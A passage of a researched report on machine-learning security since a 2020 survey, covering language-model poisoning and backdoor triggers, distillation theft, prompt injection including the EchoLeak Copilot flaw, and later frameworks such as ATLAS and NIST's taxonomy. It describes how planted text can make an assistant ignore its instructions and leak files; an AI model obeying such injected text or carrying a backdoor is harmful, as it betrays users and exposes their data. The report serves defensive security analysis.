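exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token *i*. If every token had a 1 in 50 chance, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data, and that model needed no more of them than the smallest did, although it had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

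In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The backdoor was more dangerous here because the model obeyed harmful requests that included the trigger. The fine-tuning result is probably more relevant to an ordinary company. Few companies train a language model from scratch, but nearly half of respondents in the 2023 survey of access further trained someone else's model.

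The study doesn't show that anyone can take over a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without extra training, and a more useful backdoor might need more examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further clean training gradually weakened the backdoor. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards, so applying "near-constant" to the largest ones is an extrapolation.

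Getting the documents into the training data may be the easier part. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia. Those tokens would make up about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models, which is far more text than 250 documents.

Known attacks on real systems look nothing like this experiment. NIST lists three, including the one on Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, which is a doubtful example because many of Tay's worst tweets just repeated users' words. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious emails through. In the third case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, causing VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, to misclassify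 that ransomware. The labelers who sabotaged their employer's partner, described in the 2022 questionnaire, may be a fourth case.

None of these involved a hidden trigger or a large language model. All three of NIST's cases relied on a system that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent it, as a bank's fraud filter does when the bank retrains it on recent payments. Poisoning was therefore a realistic worry for the ten organizations that chose it if their systems worked that way, but there is little public evidence that many have suffered from it.

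### Model theft on an industrial scale

Copying a language model usually means distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it covertly to someone else's model fits the survey's description of model theft.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. OpenAI had begun raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google reported similar attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

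In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
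|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | | No count | |

The periods differ too much for the table to show a trend or rank the companies. In a letter to US lawmakers described by Lawfare, Anthropic also attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. They took place between April 22 and June 5, so adding them to the 151 million would probably count some of them twice.

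The amount of ability stolen also varies from one exchange to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot used some of its exchanges to give Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, then saved at least some of those answers for training.

The evidence linking the accounts to particular companies is specific, but outsiders can't check most of it. In February, Anthropic said it had relied on internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and sometimes confirmation from industry partners. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also like new models, so this is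 stronger evidence of close attention than of copying.

In September 2026, three US agencies supported the accusations. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory's details need care, because at least one of its claims has inconsistent dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, about eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

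China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in July, saying that they lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and distillation "a common practice", according to the Associated Press (2026).

Part of this dispute is about words. In the newsletter Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that today's distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. That is a fair point about the technique, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, has himself called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, as the legal institute LawAI points out. But the argument doesn't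 address the complaint about thousands of fraudulent accounts, which the Chinese ministry's July statement didn't mention.

The accusers have a stake in these claims because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for US limits on chip exports. But three rival American companies reported the same behavior, and the disagreement is largely about how much it contributed to the accused companies' models and whether it was wrong. The six organizations that chose model theft in 2020 as the attack they feared most were right that competitors would copy valuable models through queries.

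That doesn't mean it happened to those six. The known victims sell access to general-purpose models, whereas competitors can't query a pricing algorithm that a retailer keeps on its own computers. The copying is also less complete than when researchers recovered a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries. Millions of exchanges with Claude can pass on some of its skills, but they don't produce a duplicate.

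A company that sells access to its model can't rely on limiting each customer's queries to prevent copying. NIST warns that well-resourced attackers can get around such limits. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with unrelated customers' requests.

### Privacy attacks and untrustworthy providers

There are almost no recorded cases outside research of model inversion or membership inference, the two privacy attacks on the Microsoft list. NIST has sections on real-world evasion and poisoning, but none on real-world privacy attacks. Its nearest example is a precaution by the US Census Bureau, which studied how well someone could reconstruct people's answers from published statistics. The results led the bureau to use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one person,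 for the 2020 census.

The bank that told Microsoft it wanted to protect client information was still right to worry, because private data can leak by simpler routes. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude, apparently without telling the users. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company documents. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought they were using Kimi, exposed working login credentials.

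If this account is accurate, it resembles an attack that no respondent chose in the 2020 survey, in which a malicious ML provider recovers a customer's data. In the survey's version, the provider had to extract the data from a trained model. A modern chatbot provider does not need to, because customers type their data in.

### Evasion with masks and wigs

In the second half of 2020, months after the survey appeared, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. According to NIST, people trying to claim unemployment benefits under false identities during the pandemic wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed the camera pictures and videos of someone else. NIST also cites a 2022 account by federal prosecutors of a New Jersey man who wore wigs to get fake driver's licenses past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

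Many of these attempts were physical evasion, which no organization in the survey had chosen. ID.me made no physical product, but it was exposed to them because it accepted pictures from strangers' cameras.

The 80,000 figure covers only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many people got through. It may also include several attempts by the same person. Some researchers wouldn't call a rubber mask an adversarial example, since it contains no calculated change, but it fits the survey's definition of evasion. These fraudsters used simple tricks hoping to gain money, as did the phishers who cropped and blurred images.

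The more technical attacks on security products have mostly come from researchers. NIST mentions successful evasions of Cylance's malware detector, Proofpoint's email protection and two detectors studied by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the Proofpoint case, researchers trained a substitute for the company's model and used it to plan their evasion, combining two kinds of attack feared in the survey. NIST notes that none of these demonstrations led to attacks in the wild.

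### Supply chain attacks

No organization in the 2020 survey chose supply chain attacks or flawed software dependencies. Since then, attackers have repeatedly targeted the shared code and models that ML developers download. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, giving it the same name as a PyTorch component. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version could get this package instead of the real component, and it copied files and login keys from their computers. PyTorch was one of the frameworks whose reputation had reassured security staff in the Microsoft interviews.

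Security companies have also found models on Hugging Face, a large public collection, that run hidden code when someone loads them. Some common file formats for models allow this because they can hold program instructions as well as numbers. Some of the uploads were probably tests by researchers, so the number of malicious files isn't the same as the number of attacks.

Criminals now steal access to AI accounts as well. Anthropic describes one group that stole a company's AI access keys from the company's software suppliers, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Another group broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of the provider's customers.

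These are ordinary break-ins that involve an ML product or account at some point, and ordinary precautions, such as checking a file's origin and scanning it for code, help against them. In the survey, a supply chain attack meant tampering with the model itself, which a malware scan wouldn't detect. Evidence for that kind of attack still comes mostly from experiments. NIST's example is a research attack that manipulates the randomness used during training to make a model worse at recognizing chosen categories.

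### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Suppose a bank gives its staff an assistant that summarizes customers' emails. If an email tells the assistant to ignore the bank's instructions and forward the customer's file to another address, the model may do so. This attack is called prompt injection. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves text where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, instead of entering it into the model directly.

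The omission from the 2020 list is understandable, because most of the models that companies used then produced a score or a label. A fraud filter, for example, can't follow written instructions. The closest entry on the list was reprogramming (making a model do an unintended task), which no respondent chose.

Prompt injection became a central concern because companies connected language models to private data and gave them tools for sending messages, running code and changing files. A successful injection in an assistant with both can leak documents or take actions in the user's name, while in a chatbot with neither it might just produce an embarrassing answer. The attacker needs no mathematics and no access to the training data. NIST lists prompt injection under four of its five headings for attacks on generative AI: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

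EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how this can work. Researchers found that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that criminals had exploited the flaw.

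There is less evidence of real attacks. Anthropic says that opportunistic criminals' methods include prompt injection against installations of LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models, and OpenClaw, an AI agent, but it does not say how many victims there were. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the thieves who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used a compromised laptop and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' systems.

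### What the records leave out

An attack enters the public record only if someone notices it and then someone discloses it. The number of recorded attacks is therefore roughly

*R* = *N* × *d* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of attacks, *d* is the share that victims detect and *s* is the share of those that they make public. Suppose there are 1,000 thefts of models and 1,000 poisonings. If victims detect half of the thefts and publicize half of those, 250 enter the record. If they detect 5 percent of the poisonings and publicize a tenth of those, only five do. The record would then make theft look 50 times as common.

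Real differences could be nearly as large. An AI company that sells access to its model has records of every request, and it may want lawmakers to know that a foreign competitor is copying it. A bank that discovers poisoned data in its fraud filter has good reason to fix the problem quietly, unless a reporting rule applies. The attempts against ID.me came to light because the company was already looking for benefit fraud, and nobody has a comparable reason to look for membership inference.

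Published cases are also chosen because they are interesting. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Collections such as ATLAS, the catalog run by the nonprofit MITRE, include researchers' demonstrations as well as crimes, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often criminals attack.

The wording of an entry can mislead too. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, has a summary written by AI. The first sentence reports that US agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying models. The next presents "this industrial-scale theft" as fact, although China denies it. Counting such entries would mean counting accusations, and the same campaign could also appear in company reports, a government advisory and dozens of news stories.

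Under-reporting affects some conclusions much more than others. Finding more cases wouldn't undo the evidence that fraudsters evade face checks or that companies copy each other's language models. But it could easily change the conclusions about poisoning, backdoors and privacy attacks, which together received 21 of the 29 choices in the 2020 survey. Few of these attacks are known, which leaves the fears unconfirmed but doesn't show that they were unfounded.

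## How did the survey shape later security frameworks?

The survey most clearly influenced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalog of attacks on ML systems that Microsoft and the nonprofit MITRE released on October 22, 2020. Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for such a catalog in the survey paper, and Microsoft cited the 25-of-28 figure as a reason for building one, although that figure is doubtful. Two US government bodies later cited the survey, but only to support a sentence or two in documents whose contents came from elsewhere.

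The survey's citation in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix doesn't prove that the survey influenced the matrix. Several people who worked on the matrix had also written the survey, and people who have already decided to write a framework will look for a number that justifies it.

### The catalog the paper asked for

Security analysts already had ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attacks on conventional computer systems. It describes each attack method, lists groups known to use it and suggests ways to detect it. In the survey paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar catalog for ML, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK. They argued that it was needed because research on ML attacks was booming but few practitioners knew about it. Researchers who published a new attack would register it in the catalog, so that analysts could see conventional and ML attacks together.

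The matrix followed this proposal closely. In the announcement, Microsoft cited the survey's 25 of 28 figure, said most security analysts considered attacks on ML a futuristic concern, and named analysts as the matrix's main audience. Microsoft and MITRE copied ATT&CK's layout so that analysts wouldn't have to learn a new one. The choice of audience is the best evidence that the survey affected the matrix's design as well as its publicity. The matrix could just as naturally have been written for the engineers who build models, but the interviews had given Microsoft a reason to worry about analysts in particular.

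The paper had called for attacks on ML to be added to ATT&CK, but the matrix was a separate catalog in the same style. Microsoft and MITRE filled it with attacks they had found to work against ML systems in commercial use and with lessons from Microsoft's own experience, rather than with material from the interviews. For example, Microsoft had found that attackers steal a model mainly as a step toward evading it, while the retailer in the survey feared theft because it would lose a proprietary algorithm.

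### How the matrix works

Each column of the matrix is a tactic, which is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack. The cells in the column are techniques for achieving it. The goal of reconnaissance, for instance, is to learn about the model. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) explains that an attacker could do this by reading research papers, public code and press releases, or by experimenting with the product.

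An attack usually crosses several columns. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team (employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. Without touching the code, the team queried the model enough to build a working copy, found inputs the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve resources it should have refused.

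An analyst can go through such a case and ask whether her own company would have noticed each step. At a bank, she might find that the security team records every login to the fraud filter's server but not the queries customers send to the filter. ATT&CK would have helped her with the logins, but it has no techniques for copying a model through its normal interface, because that isn't an attack on the computer or the network.

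### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

In spring 2021, MITRE, Microsoft and several new partners, including McAfee and Palo Alto Networks, released a second version of the matrix and renamed it ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Christina Liaghati of MITRE said it needed "a stronger name" to attract more users, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*.

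ATLAS has grown a great deal since then. A MITRE update note (2021) gives its size that October, and CyberDefenders gives its size in the May 2026 release.

| | October 2021 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | About 101 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 47 | About 170 |
| Case studies | 15 | 57 |

Some published counts look inconsistent because of the sub-techniques. EC-Council, a company that trains and certifies security staff, reports 170 techniques, a total that must include sub-techniques. It also counts 35 mitigations, which are ways to prevent an attack or limit its damage.

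Both releases have 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, so ATLAS partly provides the combined view of conventional and ML attacks that the survey paper called for. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers an attacker's level of access to the model, from sending queries to holding a complete copy, and "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a substitute model or building a backdoor.

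Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and moved ATLAS to monthly updates. Microsoft was one of 16 contributing companies, alongside five banks and a hospital operator. The project expanded coverage of large language models and agents, neither of which was in the 2020 survey. Cunningham and Dotter attribute the work to the spread of AI and the risks member companies had seen, and don't mention the survey. The survey is linked to this newer material only because it helped justify creating the catalog.

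### How the finding changed as others repeated it

The survey's main result lost some detail each time someone restated it. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft, MITRE Release Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix* kept the sample size, reporting that 25 of 28 organizations lacked the necessary tools. But the reporter seems to have relied on Microsoft's announcement, because the article repeats its mistaken statement that "preparation is not just limited to smaller organizations", where Microsoft clearly meant the lack of preparation.

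On the matrix's project page, Microsoft and MITRE wrote that 25 organizations "did not know how to secure their ML systems". That is different from lacking the tools, since a company can know how to protect a model without having bought or built them. Eidson, writing for MITRE, reported that 89 percent of organizations were "not equipped with tactical and strategic tools" against attacks. The phrase comes from the survey paper's abstract, which applies it to practitioners in general and gives no percentage. Someone must have calculated the figure by dividing 25 by 28 and added it to the phrase. Because Eidson left out the sample size, readers couldn't tell that the 89 percent came from 28 interviews.

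A prediction by the research firm Gartner became more alarming in the same way. In the announcement, Microsoft quoted Gartner's prediction that, through 2022, 30 percent of all *AI* cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The project page and Eidson both omitted "AI", which changed the prediction to 30 percent of cyberattacks, a far larger number.

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in the survey paper that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla "faced some degree of adversarial attacks". The project page described the companies' ML systems as having been "tricked, evaded, or misled". Eidson's article called them "compromised" and left Microsoft out of the list of examples. The Microsoft incident, which involved Tay, was the only one on the list that wasn't the work of researchers.

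None of these changes is outrageous on its own, and most shorten a sentence. But a manager who read only the later versions would think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

### NIST's two wordings

NIST gave the survey's ranking of attacks much less weight in the March 2025 edition of its terminology report on adversarial machine learning than in the previous edition, from January 2024. In 2024, NIST wrote that a Microsoft report had revealed that poisoning attacks "are considered to be the most critical vulnerability" of ML systems deployed in production. In 2025, it cited the survey only for the statement that poisoning had gained more attention in industry.

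In the survey, ten organizations had chosen poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. The 2024 wording differs from this in several ways:

- It doesn't mention who considered poisoning the most critical vulnerability, so ten organizations become something like a consensus.
- "Most critical" suggests an overall judgment of danger, but the question covered only impact.
- Poisoning is an attack, whereas a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker exploits. Respondents weren't asked to compare weaknesses in their systems.

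NIST's statement would have been accurate, and barely longer, if it had said that poisoning was the most common answer when 28 organizations named the attack that would affect them most.

The 2025 wording is safer and resembles the survey paper's remark that poisoning "has caught the attention of enterprises", but a single survey can't show that attention has grown. In the same edition, NIST added sections on real-world evasion and poisoning attacks, which are better evidence of danger than a vote by people who mostly didn't know the attacks well.

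The survey had little effect on the taxonomy itself in either edition. NIST based its classification of poisoning attacks on a framework by academic researchers, and no category, definition or recommended defense depends on the sentence that cites the survey.

The taxonomy is now moving further from the topics the survey covered. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on AI agents and defenses against those attacks. Comments are open until December 18.

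### A commission on national security

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, also cited the survey in the first chapter of its 2021 final report. In *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a summary of that chapter, the commission wrote that only three of 28 organizations had "the right tools in place to secure their ML systems", citing the survey paper in a footnote.

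NSCAI's "three of 28" is a fair count of the organizations that said yes, but it implicitly treats another three, which gave no clear answer, as unprepared. NSCAI was also arguing that the US government was unprepared, and the survey provided almost no evidence about governments. At most one government body had given a usable answer, and Siva Kumar and colleagues didn't identify its country.

NSCAI used the figure to support its claim that people who build AI systems had, with rare exceptions, treated security as an afterthought. It recommended that all government agencies develop and apply a threat framework for adversarial ML, and that the government create red teams to test AI systems. The footnote to the first recommendation gives the Microsoft and MITRE matrix as an example. The survey therefore influenced the report both as a statistic and through the matrix it had helped justify.

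Four of the seven notes in the commission's section on attacks against AI cite work by a Microsoft team and its partners, so they do not independently confirm one another. One cites the survey, two cite Microsoft's announcement of the matrix, and one cites the matrix's case studies. Siva Kumar co-wrote the survey and the announcement, and also contributed to the matrix.

NSCAI also wanted the government to apply "a security development lifecycle approach" to its own AI systems, with a focus on privacy attacks. The survey paper similarly aimed to adapt Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle to ML. This similarity is not evidence that the survey influenced NSCAI, because many software companies already used such a lifecycle, and the note attached to the recommendation cites a review of privacy attacks rather than the survey paper.

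### Microsoft's risk assessment framework

In December 2021, Microsoft published a framework for organizations to assess the security of their AI systems. Microsoft opened it with the survey's 25-of-28 figure and added that customers "simply don't know how" to secure AI systems. In the announcement, however, Microsoft didn't mention the survey and cited a newer Gartner report to show why the framework was needed.

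Apart from this opening, the framework shows little sign of the survey's influence. Microsoft adapted the framework's controls from ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and applied them to each stage of an AI system's life, from collecting data to recovering from an attack. Under one control, an organization collects data from trusted sources, keeps a list of them, and gets a manager's approval before using any others. Microsoft wanted the framework to fit into the security assessments that organizations already did. The survey paper took the same approach to the SDL, but Microsoft's choice could equally have come from long experience with customers who dislike new processes.

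The framework includes a table of suggested ratings for five kinds of attack, and readers can compare these ratings with what organizations chose in the survey.

| Attack | Times chosen in the survey | Likelihood, according to Microsoft | Impact, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | Low | High |
| Model theft | 6 | High | Low |
| Model inversion | 4 | Medium | High |
| Membership inference | 3 | Medium | Medium |
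| Evasion | 2 | High | Medium |

The interviewers hadn't asked about likelihood, so Microsoft's low likelihood rating for poisoning doesn't contradict the survey. Their question was closer to impact. Respondents and Microsoft agreed that poisoning would do great harm but disagreed about model theft, which was the respondents' second most common choice and has the lowest impact rating in Microsoft's table. That rating is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, where Microsoft lists the loss of intellectual property through model theft as something organizations should plan for.

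Combining the two ratings reverses much of the survey's order. If low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, then poisoning and model theft score 3 each, the lowest of the five attacks. Membership inference scores 4, and evasion and model inversion score 6 each. This scoring is crude, since "high" is not necessarily three times as bad as "low". Still, an organization that applied it to Microsoft's suggested ratings would give the lowest priority to the two attacks that most worried the survey's respondents.

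Microsoft didn't explain its ratings, but they don't seem to have come from the survey. The company described the table as a basic one to get organizations started, and advised them to make their own with the help of security architects, ML engineers and red teams.

### Would the frameworks have appeared anyway?

There is a good case that the later frameworks would have appeared without the survey. Microsoft had already extended its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to ML before the survey came out, and a catalog for security analysts was an obvious next step. The Threat Matrix project page lists five of the survey's eight authors among its contributors. Another Microsoft contributor, Hyrum Anderson, later co-wrote both editions of NIST's taxonomy after moving to other companies.

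The paper's request for a catalog may therefore have reflected a plan as much as the survey's findings. Respondents said they wanted guidance, but none of those quoted in the paper asked for a catalog, let alone one based on ATT&CK. Siva Kumar and colleagues chose that remedy themselves. Neither Microsoft nor MITRE has said in its announcements when their joint work began, so it could have started before the paper was finished.

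The two organizations had other reasons to build the matrix. Microsoft's announcement cites a rise in attacks on commercial ML systems, Gartner's prediction, and the first entry for an ML component in the public database of software flaws. In an interview published at the matrix's launch, MITRE gave its own reasons without citing the survey. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed its AI center, compared AI with the internet of the late 1980s, when people were too busy making it work to build in security. Charles Clancy, the head of MITRE Labs, pointed to MITRE's experience with ATT&CK and with a program for sharing aviation safety data. He argued that companies would report attacks more readily if a neutral organization collected the reports. He also thought that people often overstated the risks of AI, so the survey doesn't seem to have alarmed him.

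Microsoft's citation of the survey can't settle the question, because the company would probably have cited its own research in either case. Suppose the chance of a citation was 95 percent if the survey had caused the project, and 80 percent if Microsoft had already decided on it. If both explanations were equally likely to begin with, the citation raises the probability that the survey was the cause to only

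0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

NSCAI's citation is more informative in one respect, because the commission hadn't carried out the survey and was free to use other evidence. It shows that people outside Microsoft found the survey's number useful in arguing for action. But NSCAI also supported that argument with an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research spending went to security, so it didn't depend on the survey either.

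The survey probably helped its authors argue for work they already wanted to do, and may have persuaded them to write for security analysts first. Without it, a public catalog of attacks on ML would likely have appeared within a year or two, perhaps for a different audience. The ranking of attacks mattered even less than the finding about preparedness. If the 28 organizations had ranked evasion first instead of poisoning, NIST would have written one sentence differently in 2024, and the Threat Matrix would probably have had the same columns.

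## Which of the missing tools and processes exist now?

In the survey paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed twelve tools and processes that security teams had for ordinary software in 2020 but lacked for ML. Two now exist in usable form: a public catalog of attacks, and red teaming (attacking one's own systems). Nine others exist in part. The remaining one, a reliable way to repair a model that someone has corrupted, still does not exist.

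Five of the gaps concern building a model, three concern preparing it for release, and four concern responding to attacks on it. ML differs most from ordinary software in the last four.

### Building the model

ATLAS, the catalog that grew out of the 2020 Threat Matrix, fills the first gap.

In 2020, programmers could look up rules for writing secure Python, Java or C, but Siva Kumar and colleagues found that TensorFlow was the only ML framework with collected security guidance. NIST now has an AI version of its Secure Software Development Framework, listed among the projects on the agenda in its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). The standard list of software weaknesses, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, now includes an entry for prompt injection.

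Such guidance can't offer as much protection as the older kind. A programmer can stop attackers from slipping commands into a database by sending the program's own commands separately from the customer's data. Cisco points out that AI systems generally don't separate control from data. An engineer could follow all the guidance and still release an assistant that carries out instructions in a malicious email.

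Tools that check code have a similar limit. Static analysis maps the paths a program can take and searches them for known mistakes, without running the program. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes the result. ML engineers had some dynamic tools in 2020, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted them extended to model theft and privacy attacks. The toolbox now covers both. Static tools can find program instructions hidden in a model file, but a backdoor learned in training, such as one that approves payments of $41.17, consists only of numbers, so a scanner has no instruction to match.

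Logging has improved, at least in published guidance. Operating systems record events such as the start of a new program and send them to a central system, where analysts look for anything odd. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended that ML developers try the attacks they feared and check that each left a trace. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), now specifies what to record, including the user, the input, the output, the model's version, any documents the model retrieved and any tools it called.

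Many companies evidently don't keep such records. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the program of a May workshop, James Perry describes AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged". Perry leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, so he sees which records are missing after an attack. One reason to hesitate is that a log of every prompt also stores customers' private information, which someone could steal.

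Security analysts also share attack detection rules in a format called Sigma, so that others can run them on their own systems. ML had no equivalent in 2020. CoSAI has since published six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for security procedures that software can carry out.

The samples are less ready to use than they look. The two main steps in the playbook for poisoned training data are running a notebook of code that looks for anomalies and having a person review the scores. The playbook gives only the file name of the notebook, which contains the detection method, so a company without the notebook can't interpret the suggested anomaly threshold of 0.85. The playbook for prompt injection uses "decision" steps, which aren't among the step types that CoSAI itself lists for CACAO, so software that follows the standard strictly would probably reject it.

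### Preparing it for release

When a developer changes ordinary software, automated tools build the program, test it and check for security flaws before customers get the new version. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted these tests to include attacks on machine learning models. Engineers can now add such attacks with tools like Microsoft's Counterfit and PyRIT, and NIST has its own test platform, Dioptra.

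Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Most ordinary tests give the same result every time, but an attack on a model may work only occasionally. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, all 100 attempts in a test will fail about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The same model could pass one run of the test and fail the next, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

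Red teaming was already standard for critical software in 2020, and the US government required it of suppliers. But Siva Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company, Facebook, that had started an AI red team. AI red teaming is now well established. NVIDIA has an AI red team, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published an article on how AI red teaming fits into ordinary software evaluation. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has published reports on red teaming a deepfake detector, a language model and a hardware device.

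A red team can show that a skilled attacker would succeed, but not whether anyone will try, so its success rate doesn't predict how likely an attack is. Siva Kumar and colleagues were too optimistic in expecting red teams to help estimate that likelihood. According to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), In-Q-Tel examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 percent involved no attacker, though victims may have missed or hidden some attacks.

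The last item missing in this group was a transparency center for ML. Companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei had opened secure facilities where visitors could inspect the companies' source code. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted similar facilities for ML platforms, cloud services and models installed on devices.

Customers can now download many models and inspect them without visiting a transparency center. But reading a model's numbers reveals much less than reading source code, whether they do it at a center or on their own. Customers may also be able to check where a model came from. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced a guide to signing models alongside CoSAI's response framework. A publisher computes a digital fingerprint of the model file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key, so that a customer can detect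 later tampering. The signature proves only who published the model and that nobody has changed it since, so a dishonest publisher can still sign a model that contains a backdoor.

### How security teams number and score a flaw

A flaw found in ordinary software usually gets an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Approved organizations, many of them software companies, assign them for flaws in their own area. The survey paper's example is CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer that let attackers run their own code. Everyone can use the same name for the flaw, and a company can search its computers for the affected versions.

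The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which was current in 2020, the basic score for a flaw that affects only the component containing it is the sum of two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other four values depend on where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a victim has to do something. The total is rounded up to one decimal place and can't exceed 10.

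The Internet Explorer flaw could cause a high loss of all three kinds, so its impact score was 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87. An attacker could exploit it over a network (0.85) without an account (0.85), but the attack was complex (0.44) and the victim had to open a web page (0.62), so its exploitability score was about 1.62. The two scores add up to 7.49, which rounds up to the 7.5 that Siva Kumar and colleagues report.

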